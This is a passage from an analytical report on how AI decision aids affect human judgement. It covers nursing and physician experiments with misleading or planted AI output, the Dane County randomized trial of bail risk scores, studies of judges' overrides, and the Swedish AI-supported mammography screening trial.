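Morey, Rayo and Woods, of Ohio State University, published one of the largest experiments of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Each participant reviewed the vital signs, laboratory results and basic details, such as age, of ten past intensive-care patients, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. A good assessor would report high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

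Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both. The algorithm performed well on some patients and badly on others, so the quality of the AI's help varied.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

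A loss of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients. Suppose that, without AI, participants rate their concern three points higher for emergencies than for other patients. A 60% improvement widens this gap to 4.8 points, a 100% loss removes it, and a 120% loss reverses it, so that participants are slightly more concerned about the patients who are not in danger.

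Adding the annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction and so might have helped participants spot that it was bad. Rayo said that the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Annotations alone influenced participants in the same way as predictions, but less strongly.

This is more direct evidence for Green's claim than most of what he cited, because it compares checking a prediction with judging alone on the same patients. The algorithm predicted poorly for some patients whom participants without AI judged easily. When participants saw misleading predictions for these patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, so checking the prediction was harder than judging alone. The predictions made the task easier for patients on whom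 the algorithm was accurate.

The losses were larger than the gains, but the tool could still help on average if bad predictions were rare enough. As a rough guide, suppose every prediction produced either the largest gain, about 60%, or the largest loss, about 108%. Participants would then do better on average with the tool as long as no more than about 36% of its predictions were bad.

Anyone who gives weight to a usually accurate algorithm will do worse when it is wrong, but a good reviewer would reduce the harm by giving a prediction less weight when the patient's data contradict it. In follow-up analyses, the researchers found that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. They believe the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and that participants were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

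The experiment had 462 participants, so its averages for these ten patients are precise, but ten is a small sample of the patients a hospital will see. Only a few of the ten can have received the most misleading predictions, so the largest losses may depend on what was unusual about those few. Most participants were also still in training.

### Joint Activity Testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method Joint Activity Testing. They have used it since 2020, mostly in projects with 20 to 30 participants. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements they propose for AI in safety-critical work. Testers should measure how well people and AI perform together, and cover the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak.

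Green's plan already includes the first requirement. The second specifies what kinds of cases the test should contain, which Green left open. A hospital using this method would assess nurses' performance separately for cases where the algorithm does well, moderately and badly, instead of averaging the results.

The researchers concede that this kind of testing takes more time, money and expertise than testing an algorithm alone. They are developing software and a simplified guide so that organisations can test earlier, before changes to a system become too expensive.

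### Doctors given flawed recommendations

In the nursing experiment, the prediction appeared on the screen whether or not participants wanted it. Qazi and colleagues let doctors choose whether to consult an AI system in their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources.

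The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two equal groups. One group received GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors inserted for three of the six patients. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research. Three doctors who did not know each participant's group then scored the answers. The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

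| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These results average over flawed and sound recommendations. If the three flawed ones caused the whole loss, the average loss per flawed case was about 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 on the leading diagnosis. If 5% of recommendations were wrong instead of half, the same 28-point loss per flawed case would lower the average reasoning score by only 1.4 points.

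The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. On the same assumption, doctors scored roughly 60% on the cases with flawed recommendations. If they would also have scored 60% alone, the loss came only from not getting good advice. Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but they would have needed a third group, working without AI, to measure how much of it came from doctors being misled.

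An earlier pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, did include such a comparison. General practitioners diagnosed skin conditions before and after seeing fictitious AI output. Their rate of correct diagnoses rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the output was right and fell by 24 points when it was wrong. Their confidence in their decisions also rose by 5.7 points after they saw the wrong output.

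Qazi's trial also can't show whether the AI course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a doctor's commentary on this research, reads the trial as finding that the training made no difference. But the trial shows only that trained doctors still did worse with flawed recommendations, and untrained doctors' performance might have dropped more.

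A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training. Three of the six AI recommendations again contained errors. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average of three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

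The traffic light did part of the checking for the doctors, much as the second model did in Noti and Chen's experiment with selective advice. It may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake, other models may make the same one and give it a green light. They are less likely to share an error that a researcher inserted.

### Doctors who could see the results

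In those trials, doctors had to judge a recommendation before learning how the patient fared. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would detect a faulty system if they could see the outcomes. In one experiment, 105 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

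After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered. Even so, doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and doctors failed to realise this.

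Individual doctors had fairly weak evidence that the labels were wrong. At those treatment rates, a doctor would see the drug's effect on about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. Chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time. A doctor who initially had some trust in the AI could therefore reasonably have kept some of it. Still, the experiment shows that doctors can't be relied on to detect wrong labels by seeing outcomes, even when outcomes arrive immediately and for every patient, which is rare in practice.

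### Teaching experts who noticed errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured error detection separately from changes in people's final judgements. The paper is named after an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and visual design. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities without AI. They then saw the system's rating and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own rating.

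The researchers had altered some of EduPanel's ratings by at least two points. They told participants that the system could be wrong and that they should verify its ratings, but not that any errors were deliberate. The analysis covered 26 planted errors and 80 unaltered ratings that were within one point of the reference answer. Participants were counted as catching an error if they gave the altered rating an agreement score of 1 or 2.

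| | Low agreement |
|---|---|
| Correct AI ratings | 10% |
| All planted errors | 44% |
| Ratings altered to be too high | 51% |
| Ratings altered to be too low | 40% |
| Errors of two points | 29% |
| Errors of three points | 41% |
| Errors of four points | 55% |

Participants missed more than half of the planted errors but were more than four times as likely to object to one as to a correct rating. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, the same as that of the better of the two reviewers in the worked example.

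Participants changed their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and in 17% of cases with a correct AI rating. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad rating without changing their own. But someone who has already made an independent judgement should usually keep it after seeing a wrong AI rating. Of the roughly 66 revisions made after seeing planted errors, only about 11 moved towards the error. The experiment may therefore make the system look safer than it would be for people who saw its rating first and had no earlier judgement to keep.

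When the researchers had not altered the AI's ratings, participants' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw them. No group reconsidered the videos without AI, so part of the improvement may have come from considering each video a second time. The reference answers came from one researcher, who had seen the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues instead calculated the reference only from participants' first ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

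### How planted errors differ from real ones

Planted errors are usually much more common than real ones. In the EduPanel experiment, the researchers altered 34 of 120 ratings, though they later excluded eight of the 34 from the analysis. Only six of the 86 unaltered ratings were more than one point from the reference answer. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial in lung pathology, the AI system was wrong in 2.3% of assisted readings. In Qazi's trial, half of the recommendations in the altered set were wrong.

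The share of objections that are correct depends on how common errors are, even if people are just as good at spotting them. In the EduPanel analysis, about 59% of participants' objections were to planted errors. If only 5% of ratings were wrong, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 22 correct objections and 95 false alarms per 1,000 ratings, so 19% of objections would be correct. A supervisor who saw so many false alarms might start ignoring objections. People may also become less watchful when errors are rare, and a short test cannot show how they will behave after months of mostly correct advice.

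Real errors may also be harder to notice than planted ones. The EduPanel researchers did not plant errors that participants could have caught only with knowledge from outside the video. One video wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of cell division, when it happens before division begins. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. They would probably not have objected if the AI had also marked it correct.

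Real systems also tend to fail on cases that people find difficult, whereas an experimenter can put an error into an easy case. A language model may support its mistake with a plausible citation, as happened in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues. Researchers can avoid some of these differences by using mistakes the system made on past cases, if someone has discovered them.

The share of AI errors that people catch varies widely. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Neither this figure nor EduPanel's 44% is a general measure of how well people check AI. Even within the EduPanel experiment, the rate would have been close to 29% if all the errors had been two points.

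Participants who suspect they are being tested may check the output more carefully than they would at work. A warning that the system can be wrong may have the same effect, although many employers would also give this warning. Researchers could measure the warning's effect by giving it only to some participants, chosen at random. A run of correct suggestions at the start, as in the mammography experiment, may instead make participants trust the system more and check less carefully.

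### From a test result to a decision

Before adopting a system, an agency can plant errors in its output to test how staff respond to particular failures. A hospital could show nurses the same misleading predictions in two forms, a red bar and a plain number, and choose the display that harms their judgments less. It could also decide in advance how many dangerous errors nurses must catch before it will buy the tool.

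The test cannot show how often these failures will happen, because the experimenters decide how many to include. The agency has to estimate the system's error rate separately, by measuring its standalone accuracy on cases like its own. If e is the share of cases in which the system is wrong, R is how often staff are right when the system is right, and W is how often they are right when it is wrong, then:

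expected accuracy = (1 − e)R + eW

For the nurses in the first example, R is 98% and W is 40%. Their expected accuracy is 95.1% if the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and 89.3% if it is wrong in 15%. They would do better without the tool if it were wrong in more than about 31% of cases. The calculation assumes that nurses respond in the same way however often the tool fails, and that the errors in the test resemble the ones they will see at work.

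Testers can plant only errors they have thought of, and past cases contain only failures that have already happened. A software update or a new group of patients may produce different failures. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn in AI Frontiers against relying on fixing each failure that a test reveals, since every test will miss some and a fix can introduce new ones. They recommend focusing on helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

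## A randomized trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin court

A judge setting bail doesn't know the right answer to a case, unlike researchers who plant an error in an AI system's output. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody finds out whether release would have led to a new crime. Researchers can still compare a judge's decisions with and without a risk score, as they did in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an early analysis by Imai and others, describes it as the first randomized trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases.

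### How the trial worked

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner holds a short hearing and chooses between a signature bond and cash bail. Most of the research papers call the commissioner the judge. A signature bond is a signed promise to return to court and costs nothing. With cash bail, the defendant must deposit money to leave jail.

The risk score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for the defendant's age, current charge and record. Under the points listed in Imai's lecture *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), a 21-year-old with another charge pending and one earlier conviction gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points for the risk of a new crime, which converts to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. One missed court date in the past two years would add a point and raise the result to 5. The PSA also rates the risk of missing court from 1 to 6 and flags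 a high risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines these results with county policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, court staff calculated risk scores for every case but showed them to the judge only if the case number was even. In those cases, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. Another employee, the clerk, numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Only the clerk knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record.

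PBS Wisconsin described one hearing in which the score may have determined the outcome. The defendant had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defence for a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA result, which supported a signature bond.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, with only one case per person. The judge saw the score in 948 of these cases and not in the other 943. The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation.

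| Recommendation | Judge had not seen it | Judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Either | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

The score influenced the judge's decisions only slightly. It raised agreement between those decisions and the recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. When shown a recommendation for cash bail, the judge rejected it almost half the time. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases both with and without the score, so the score mainly affected which defendants had to pay.

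### What nobody learns about detained defendants

An agency cannot find out whether the judge or the score is right by checking past decisions and scores against what defendants went on to do. Suppose a judge who hasn't seen the score releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains 30.

| | Released, no new crime | Released, new crime | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score recommends release | 44 | 6 | 10 |
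| Score recommends detention | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Nobody can say how many of the 30 detained defendants would have committed a crime if released. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the judge's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see.

Among the 70 released defendants, the judge was right in 56 cases and the score in 52 (44 + 8). But this comparison favours the judge, because it leaves out everyone the judge may have detained unnecessarily.

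Including the detained defendants doesn't show whether the judge or the score is right more often. The 20 whom both would detain don't affect the comparison, because the judge and the score are either both right or both wrong about each one. The result depends on the ten whom the judge detained and the score would have released. If none of the ten would have offended, the score is right in six more cases than the judge, but if all of them would have, the judge is right in 14 more cases than the score.

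Researchers sometimes assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, but a judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat described in the police report. In the example, 6 of the 50 released defendants whose scores also favoured release (12%) committed a new crime. At that rate, only about one of the ten whom the judge detained despite such scores would have offended, and the score would be more accurate than the judge. If four of the ten would have offended, the judge would be more accurate.

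Cash bail in Dane County creates the same problem, even though some defendants pay it and go home. Researchers can see what those defendants did after paying, but not what they would have done on a signature bond.

### Comparing the judge with and without the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge every decision by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. A signature bond is a mistake if the defendant then commits a new crime. Cash bail is a mistake if the defendant would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. The overall cost of a set of decisions is

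cost = (share released who commit a new crime) + ℓ × (share given unnecessary cash bail)

Both shares are out of all cases, and "released" means given a signature bond. The number ℓ is the weight given to unnecessary cash bail relative to a new crime by someone on a signature bond. If ℓ is 1, the weighted total is the share of decisions that were wrong.

Researchers can observe the share of defendants who correctly get a signature bond but not the share who get cash bail unnecessarily. Randomization still lets them estimate how the score changes the second share. Because case numbers have nothing to do with the defendants, the two groups should, apart from chance, contain the same proportion of people who would commit no crime if released, whatever that proportion is. Each of these people gets either a correct signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. If showing the score raises the first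 share by one percentage point, it must lower the second by one point.

The next table applies this reasoning to the counts in the early analysis by Imai and others. Differences are in percentage points.

| Share of all cases | Without the score | With the score | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 (−4.8 to 2.7) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 (−3.8 to 5.2) |
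| Unnecessary cash bail | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 (−5.2 to 3.8) |
| All wrong decisions | Unknown | Unknown | −1.7 (−9.0 to 5.5) |

On these figures, the judge made slightly fewer mistakes with the score, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated outcomes, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and also found no statistically significant effect on mistakes, overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants.

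The researchers call their estimates relatively precise, but the trial rules out only a large improvement and could have missed a smaller, useful one. If seeing a recommendation never pushed the judge away from it, the score changed about 5.6% of decisions. Even if all of those changes had been correct, the share of wrong decisions would have fallen by only 5.6 percentage points. Given the uncertainty in the table, a study of this size would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting such a fall.

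### Why the score alone can only be bounded

The trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone. Researchers can calculate the recommendation for every defendant, but not how often it was right. As in the invented example, the uncertainty comes from defendants for whom the judge set cash bail but the recommendation was a signature bond. They made up 89 of the 943 cases decided without the score, or 9.4%.

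When the judge saw the score, only 7.4% of cases fell into this category, so researchers could see how more of the people with a favourable recommendation behaved on a signature bond. Because randomization made the two groups alike, these observations also limit what could be true of the group decided without the score. Each person whose behaviour is still unknown counts twice in the comparison, since either the judge was right and the score wrong, or the reverse. The difference in mistakes between the judge and the score could therefore lie anywhere in a range up to about 15 percentage points wide (2 × 7.4), before allowing for chance.

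A range can still be enough to answer some questions. In the group decided without the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and cash bail to 89 people for whom it recommended signature bonds. Even if all 89 received cash bail unnecessarily, following the score would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did if more than 89 of the 195 committed no new crime. This is likely, since 70% of everyone on a signature bond in that group committed none.

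Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have caused substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge deciding without it, both overall and among male and non-white defendants. The results were similar when they compared the score with the judge who had seen it. The score did not clearly prevent more new crimes by people on signature bonds.

Whether to prefer the judge without the score or the score alone depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The next table gives the lowest value of ℓ at which the data clearly favour the judge. The figures for missed court dates and violent crime come from a longer version of the paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

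| Outcome to avoid | Data favour the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least |
|---|---|
| Missed court date | 1.63 times as bad |
| New crime | 1.78 times as bad |
| New violent crime | 0.35 times as bad |

Below these values, the data did not clearly favour either. The data never favoured the score alone, even when the researchers counted one kind of mistake as 100 times as bad as the other. The paper describes the score as less accurate than the judge, but for new crimes overall the evidence for this is clear only for unnecessary cash bail. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the comparison is inconclusive.

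The figure for violent crime needs particular care because it counts cash bail as unnecessary for anyone who would not have committed a new violent crime, even someone who would have skipped court. Only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent crime, so almost all cash bail is unnecessary by this standard, and whoever requires it less often will look better. The recommendation, however, also takes account of missed court dates and other crimes.

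The researchers also looked for the cases in which a judge should see the score. The best simple rule showed it only when a defendant had fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime, and also had the violence flag. They estimated that this rule would lower the rate of mistakes by one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

The researchers then tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the facts used to calculate the PSA. It too would have required unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge did. Newer models are far more capable, but with only these facts they would still lack what the judge learned from the police report and the lawyers.

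### What the other analyses found

The early analysis by Imai and others also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but it reported possible differences between men and women. With the score, 84% of women and 72% of men received signature bonds, compared with 79% and 74% without it. The score may therefore have widened an existing gap in how the judge treated men and women, though differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

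That analysis asked a harder question than whether a defendant would offend on a signature bond. It also considered what the same person would do under a stricter decision, and distinguished three groups:

- *Preventable* cases are people who would offend only under the more lenient decision.
- *Risky* cases are people who would offend under either decision.
- *Safe* cases are people who would offend under neither.

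Cash bail prevents a crime only in the first group, but Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as the correct decision for both groups. They accept this limitation because separating the groups requires assumptions that randomization cannot guarantee.

In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the final report on the whole trial, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend on a signature bond but not under a stricter decision, such as low cash bail. If these people were no more common among the roughly 5.6% of defendants for whom the score changed the decision, the score could alter the rate of new crime by at most about 0.3 percentage points, which is too little for a trial of this size to detect.

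The report found clear changes in decisions. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. But among all defendants, 28% committed a new crime when the commissioner saw the score and 27% when the commissioner did not, which is no clear difference. The score also did not change how often defendants missed court or committed violent crimes, how long they spent in jail, or the measures of racial fairness.

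Griffin and colleagues suggest that a second reason for these results is the PSA's poor prediction of behaviour in Dane County. Defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. However, this comparison covers only defendants who spent at least one day out of jail before their cases ended. If judges kept the most dangerous high-scoring defendants in jail, the score will look weaker than it is.

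### Doubts about the design

The same judges decided cases with and without the score. A judge who had seen hundreds of scores could have learned which factors raise the PSA score and considered them in cases without one, much as Green and Chen's participants seem to have learned from their model's earlier predictions. If this happened in Dane County, the two groups of decisions would become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the effect of introducing the score.

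Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the score in one case does not affect decisions in others. To make this more plausible, they kept only each person's first arrest, so that no decision they analyzed could be affected by a judge remembering the defendant's score from an earlier hearing in the trial. But judges could still learn how the PSA works. The researchers could have avoided this by having some judges always see the score and others never see it, but they would have needed many judges.

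The method also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. But the recommendation also covered supervision, and judges could order conditions such as drug testing or regular check-ins. If judges who saw the score supervised risky defendants more closely, some of those defendants might have committed fewer crimes on signature bonds even if the judges were no better at choosing whom to release. Griffin and colleagues report that prosecutors and defence lawyers received the score too. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving it to judges and lawyers together, including any change in what the lawyers argued.

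A result from one county may not apply elsewhere. Judges in Dane County released most defendants even when they did not see the score, and a judge in a stricter court might respond differently to a recommendation for release. Ben-Michael and colleagues also analyze the decisions as if one judge had made them all, so they cannot show whether the score helped some judges and misled others.

The comparison with the score alone is narrower still, because the recommendations depended on the county's cutoff between a signature bond and cash bail as well as on the PSA's predictions. The county's formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. The county could have avoided some unnecessary cash bail by raising the cutoff, without changing anyone's PSA scores.

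It is also unclear whether the judge could tell the score's correct recommendations from its wrong ones. A judge who required cash bail less often than the score recommended would avoid many unnecessary bail decisions even without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues separately analyzed the cases in which the judge disagreed with the recommendation and found no clear sign that seeing the score led to more correct overrides. This analysis tested the effect of showing the score, so it doesn't establish whether the overrides were better than the recommendations they replaced.

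### What judges' overrides show elsewhere

Without a trial, researchers can partly overcome selective labels if courts assign cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so researchers can use the lenient judges' extra releases to estimate how some of the defendants that strict judges detained would have behaved. They still need assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain.

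The review *Man and machine* describes a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues used this method and found that a machine-learning model could outperform judges. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and gave too much weight to the current charge. In simulations, following the model could have reduced crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The results may differ from those in Dane County because of the judges, the data or the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on local cases and could choose how many defendants it would release, whereas the PSA was a simple points system with a fixed recommendation.

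Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also used random assignment in their study of judges' overrides. The few judges who did better than the algorithm were much less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, although this was a weak predictor of whether a defendant would offend or miss court.

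Both groups used information the algorithm left out, but only some of it was useful. A court that simply encourages judges to use their discretion may therefore get more bad overrides along with the good ones. It might do better to find out which facts the successful judges notice and share them with the others. Since these patterns come from a small sample of judges, the court would need to test whether such advice helps.

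Stevenson and Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced in 2003 to help judges choose which offenders could avoid prison. *Man and machine* reports that judges' departures from the score's recommendations were related to the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, always following the score would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. To estimate reoffending, they assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, the same assumption that could mislead researchers in the invented example.

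Judges also base sentences on more than predictions. A judge may accept that a young defendant is likely to reoffend and still choose a lighter punishment because of the defendant's age. It would be a mistake to count that decision as a failed attempt to correct the score, because the judge wasn't disputing the prediction. This is less of a problem with bail decisions where judges may legally consider only the risks of flight and new crime.

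### Testing a prediction tool as an intervention

Before the trial, a county could have measured how well the PSA predicted missed court dates and new crimes. This would not have shown that commissioners would change few decisions, or that those decisions had little effect on crime. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that agencies should treat a prediction tool as a change in policy and ask how it changes decisions, how those decisions affect people, and whether the same money would achieve more if spent differently.

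Liu and colleagues give examples of the process failing at different points. A widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients who had it in an outside evaluation, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. In a large trial, caseworkers mostly ignored a tool's recommendations of programmes for jobseekers. Wisconsin's system for identifying pupils likely to drop out of school appeared to have little or no effect on how they did.

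A better prediction would have helped with the first of these, but not necessarily the other two. A school may correctly identify the pupils at risk and have no effective help to offer them. Even a perfect forecast of new crimes would do little in Dane County if cash bail were the only available response and it stopped almost nobody from offending.

The choice of comparison also matters. Liu and colleagues point out that without an algorithm, an agency would still use staff judgement, simple rules or both. The Dane County trial compared the PSA with judges' ordinary decisions, but did not test a cheaper alternative, such as giving judges a clear summary of the defendant's record without a score. The printout contained both a summary and a score, so any benefit could have come from the summary.

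Evidence from before and after a tool's introduction is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced a risk score, but they warn that such tools are often introduced alongside other reforms. *Man and machine* describes a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending when courts used risk assessments, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dane County provided the score in half of its cases and withheld it in the other half during the same period, so any other reform would have affected both groups.

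### What a field trial can settle before wider adoption

A court can run such a trial while the judge still decides every case. It needs only to calculate the score for everyone and withhold it in a random half of cases. The trial can show whether people in that court decide differently with the score, and whether the score does any large good or harm. In Green's proposed sequence of tests, the trial would come after laboratory studies with practitioners and before full adoption.

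Dane County began providing the score in all eligible cases on 3 January 2020, as county official Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The researchers still had to follow defendants for up to two years, and they delivered their final findings in January 2024, after commissioners had been using the score in every eligible case for four years. The trial could therefore inform a decision to keep the PSA, but not the decision to extend it to all eligible cases.

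A court should also decide before a trial what is the smallest benefit that would justify using the scores, because this determines how many cases the trial needs. Given the variation in the Dane County data, a trial would need about 3,300 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5.6 percentage points in wrong decisions, and about 25,500 in each group for a fall of two points. The interim analysis had fewer than 950 cases in each group, and the full trial had about 2,400.

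Few counties could collect enough cases to detect the smaller effect, but several could pool their cases. Griffin and colleagues' research group is conducting trials of the PSA elsewhere and plans to report the combined results. If the counties use different bail practices, these trials may also help show whether the score failed in Dane County because it predicted poorly or because bail had so little effect.

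Data from one trial can also help a court choose what to test next. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method works for any rule whose recommendations researchers can calculate from the recorded facts, as they did with Llama 3. A county could use the method to discard a new score that would clearly recommend unnecessary cash bail too often, but the county would still need another trial to learn how judges respond to a score that looks promising.

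## The Swedish mammography trial and changes in behaviour over time

The Dane County trial gave judges a score and left the rest of the hearing unchanged. Researchers in southwest Sweden changed more of the process by using an AI system to determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram. They tested the whole arrangement on about 106,000 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022.

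### How the AI divided the work

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in this screening programme, and the second can see the first one's assessment. They clear the woman or recall her for more tests, and they can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting. In the trial, a computer randomly assigned each woman to this standard procedure or to the AI arrangement.

The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had to read the images before turning on the marks. The system flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false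 alarm.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report interim results for the first 80,000 women. Their figures show how the AI sorted the examinations in its group:

| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 |

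The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, and describe their aim as "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist who knows that an examination is low-risk should raise fewer false alarms, and one who knows that it is high-risk should miss fewer cancers. Most human oversight policies rely on people to resist an algorithm's influence when the algorithm is wrong, whereas the trial used that influence to direct the radiologists' attention.

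### What the trial found

The Lancet published the trial's final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. The table combines these results with counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025).

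| | AI arrangement | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI arrangement found more cancers with no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial's main aim was to show that the AI arrangement would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly met this aim.

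In the interim results, radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group. Most of this reduction follows from the rules, because about 92% of the examinations in that group had only one reader. Consensus meetings were about equally common in both groups. More meetings in the AI group would have offset some of the reduction in work. The researchers counted readings and did not measure the time saved.

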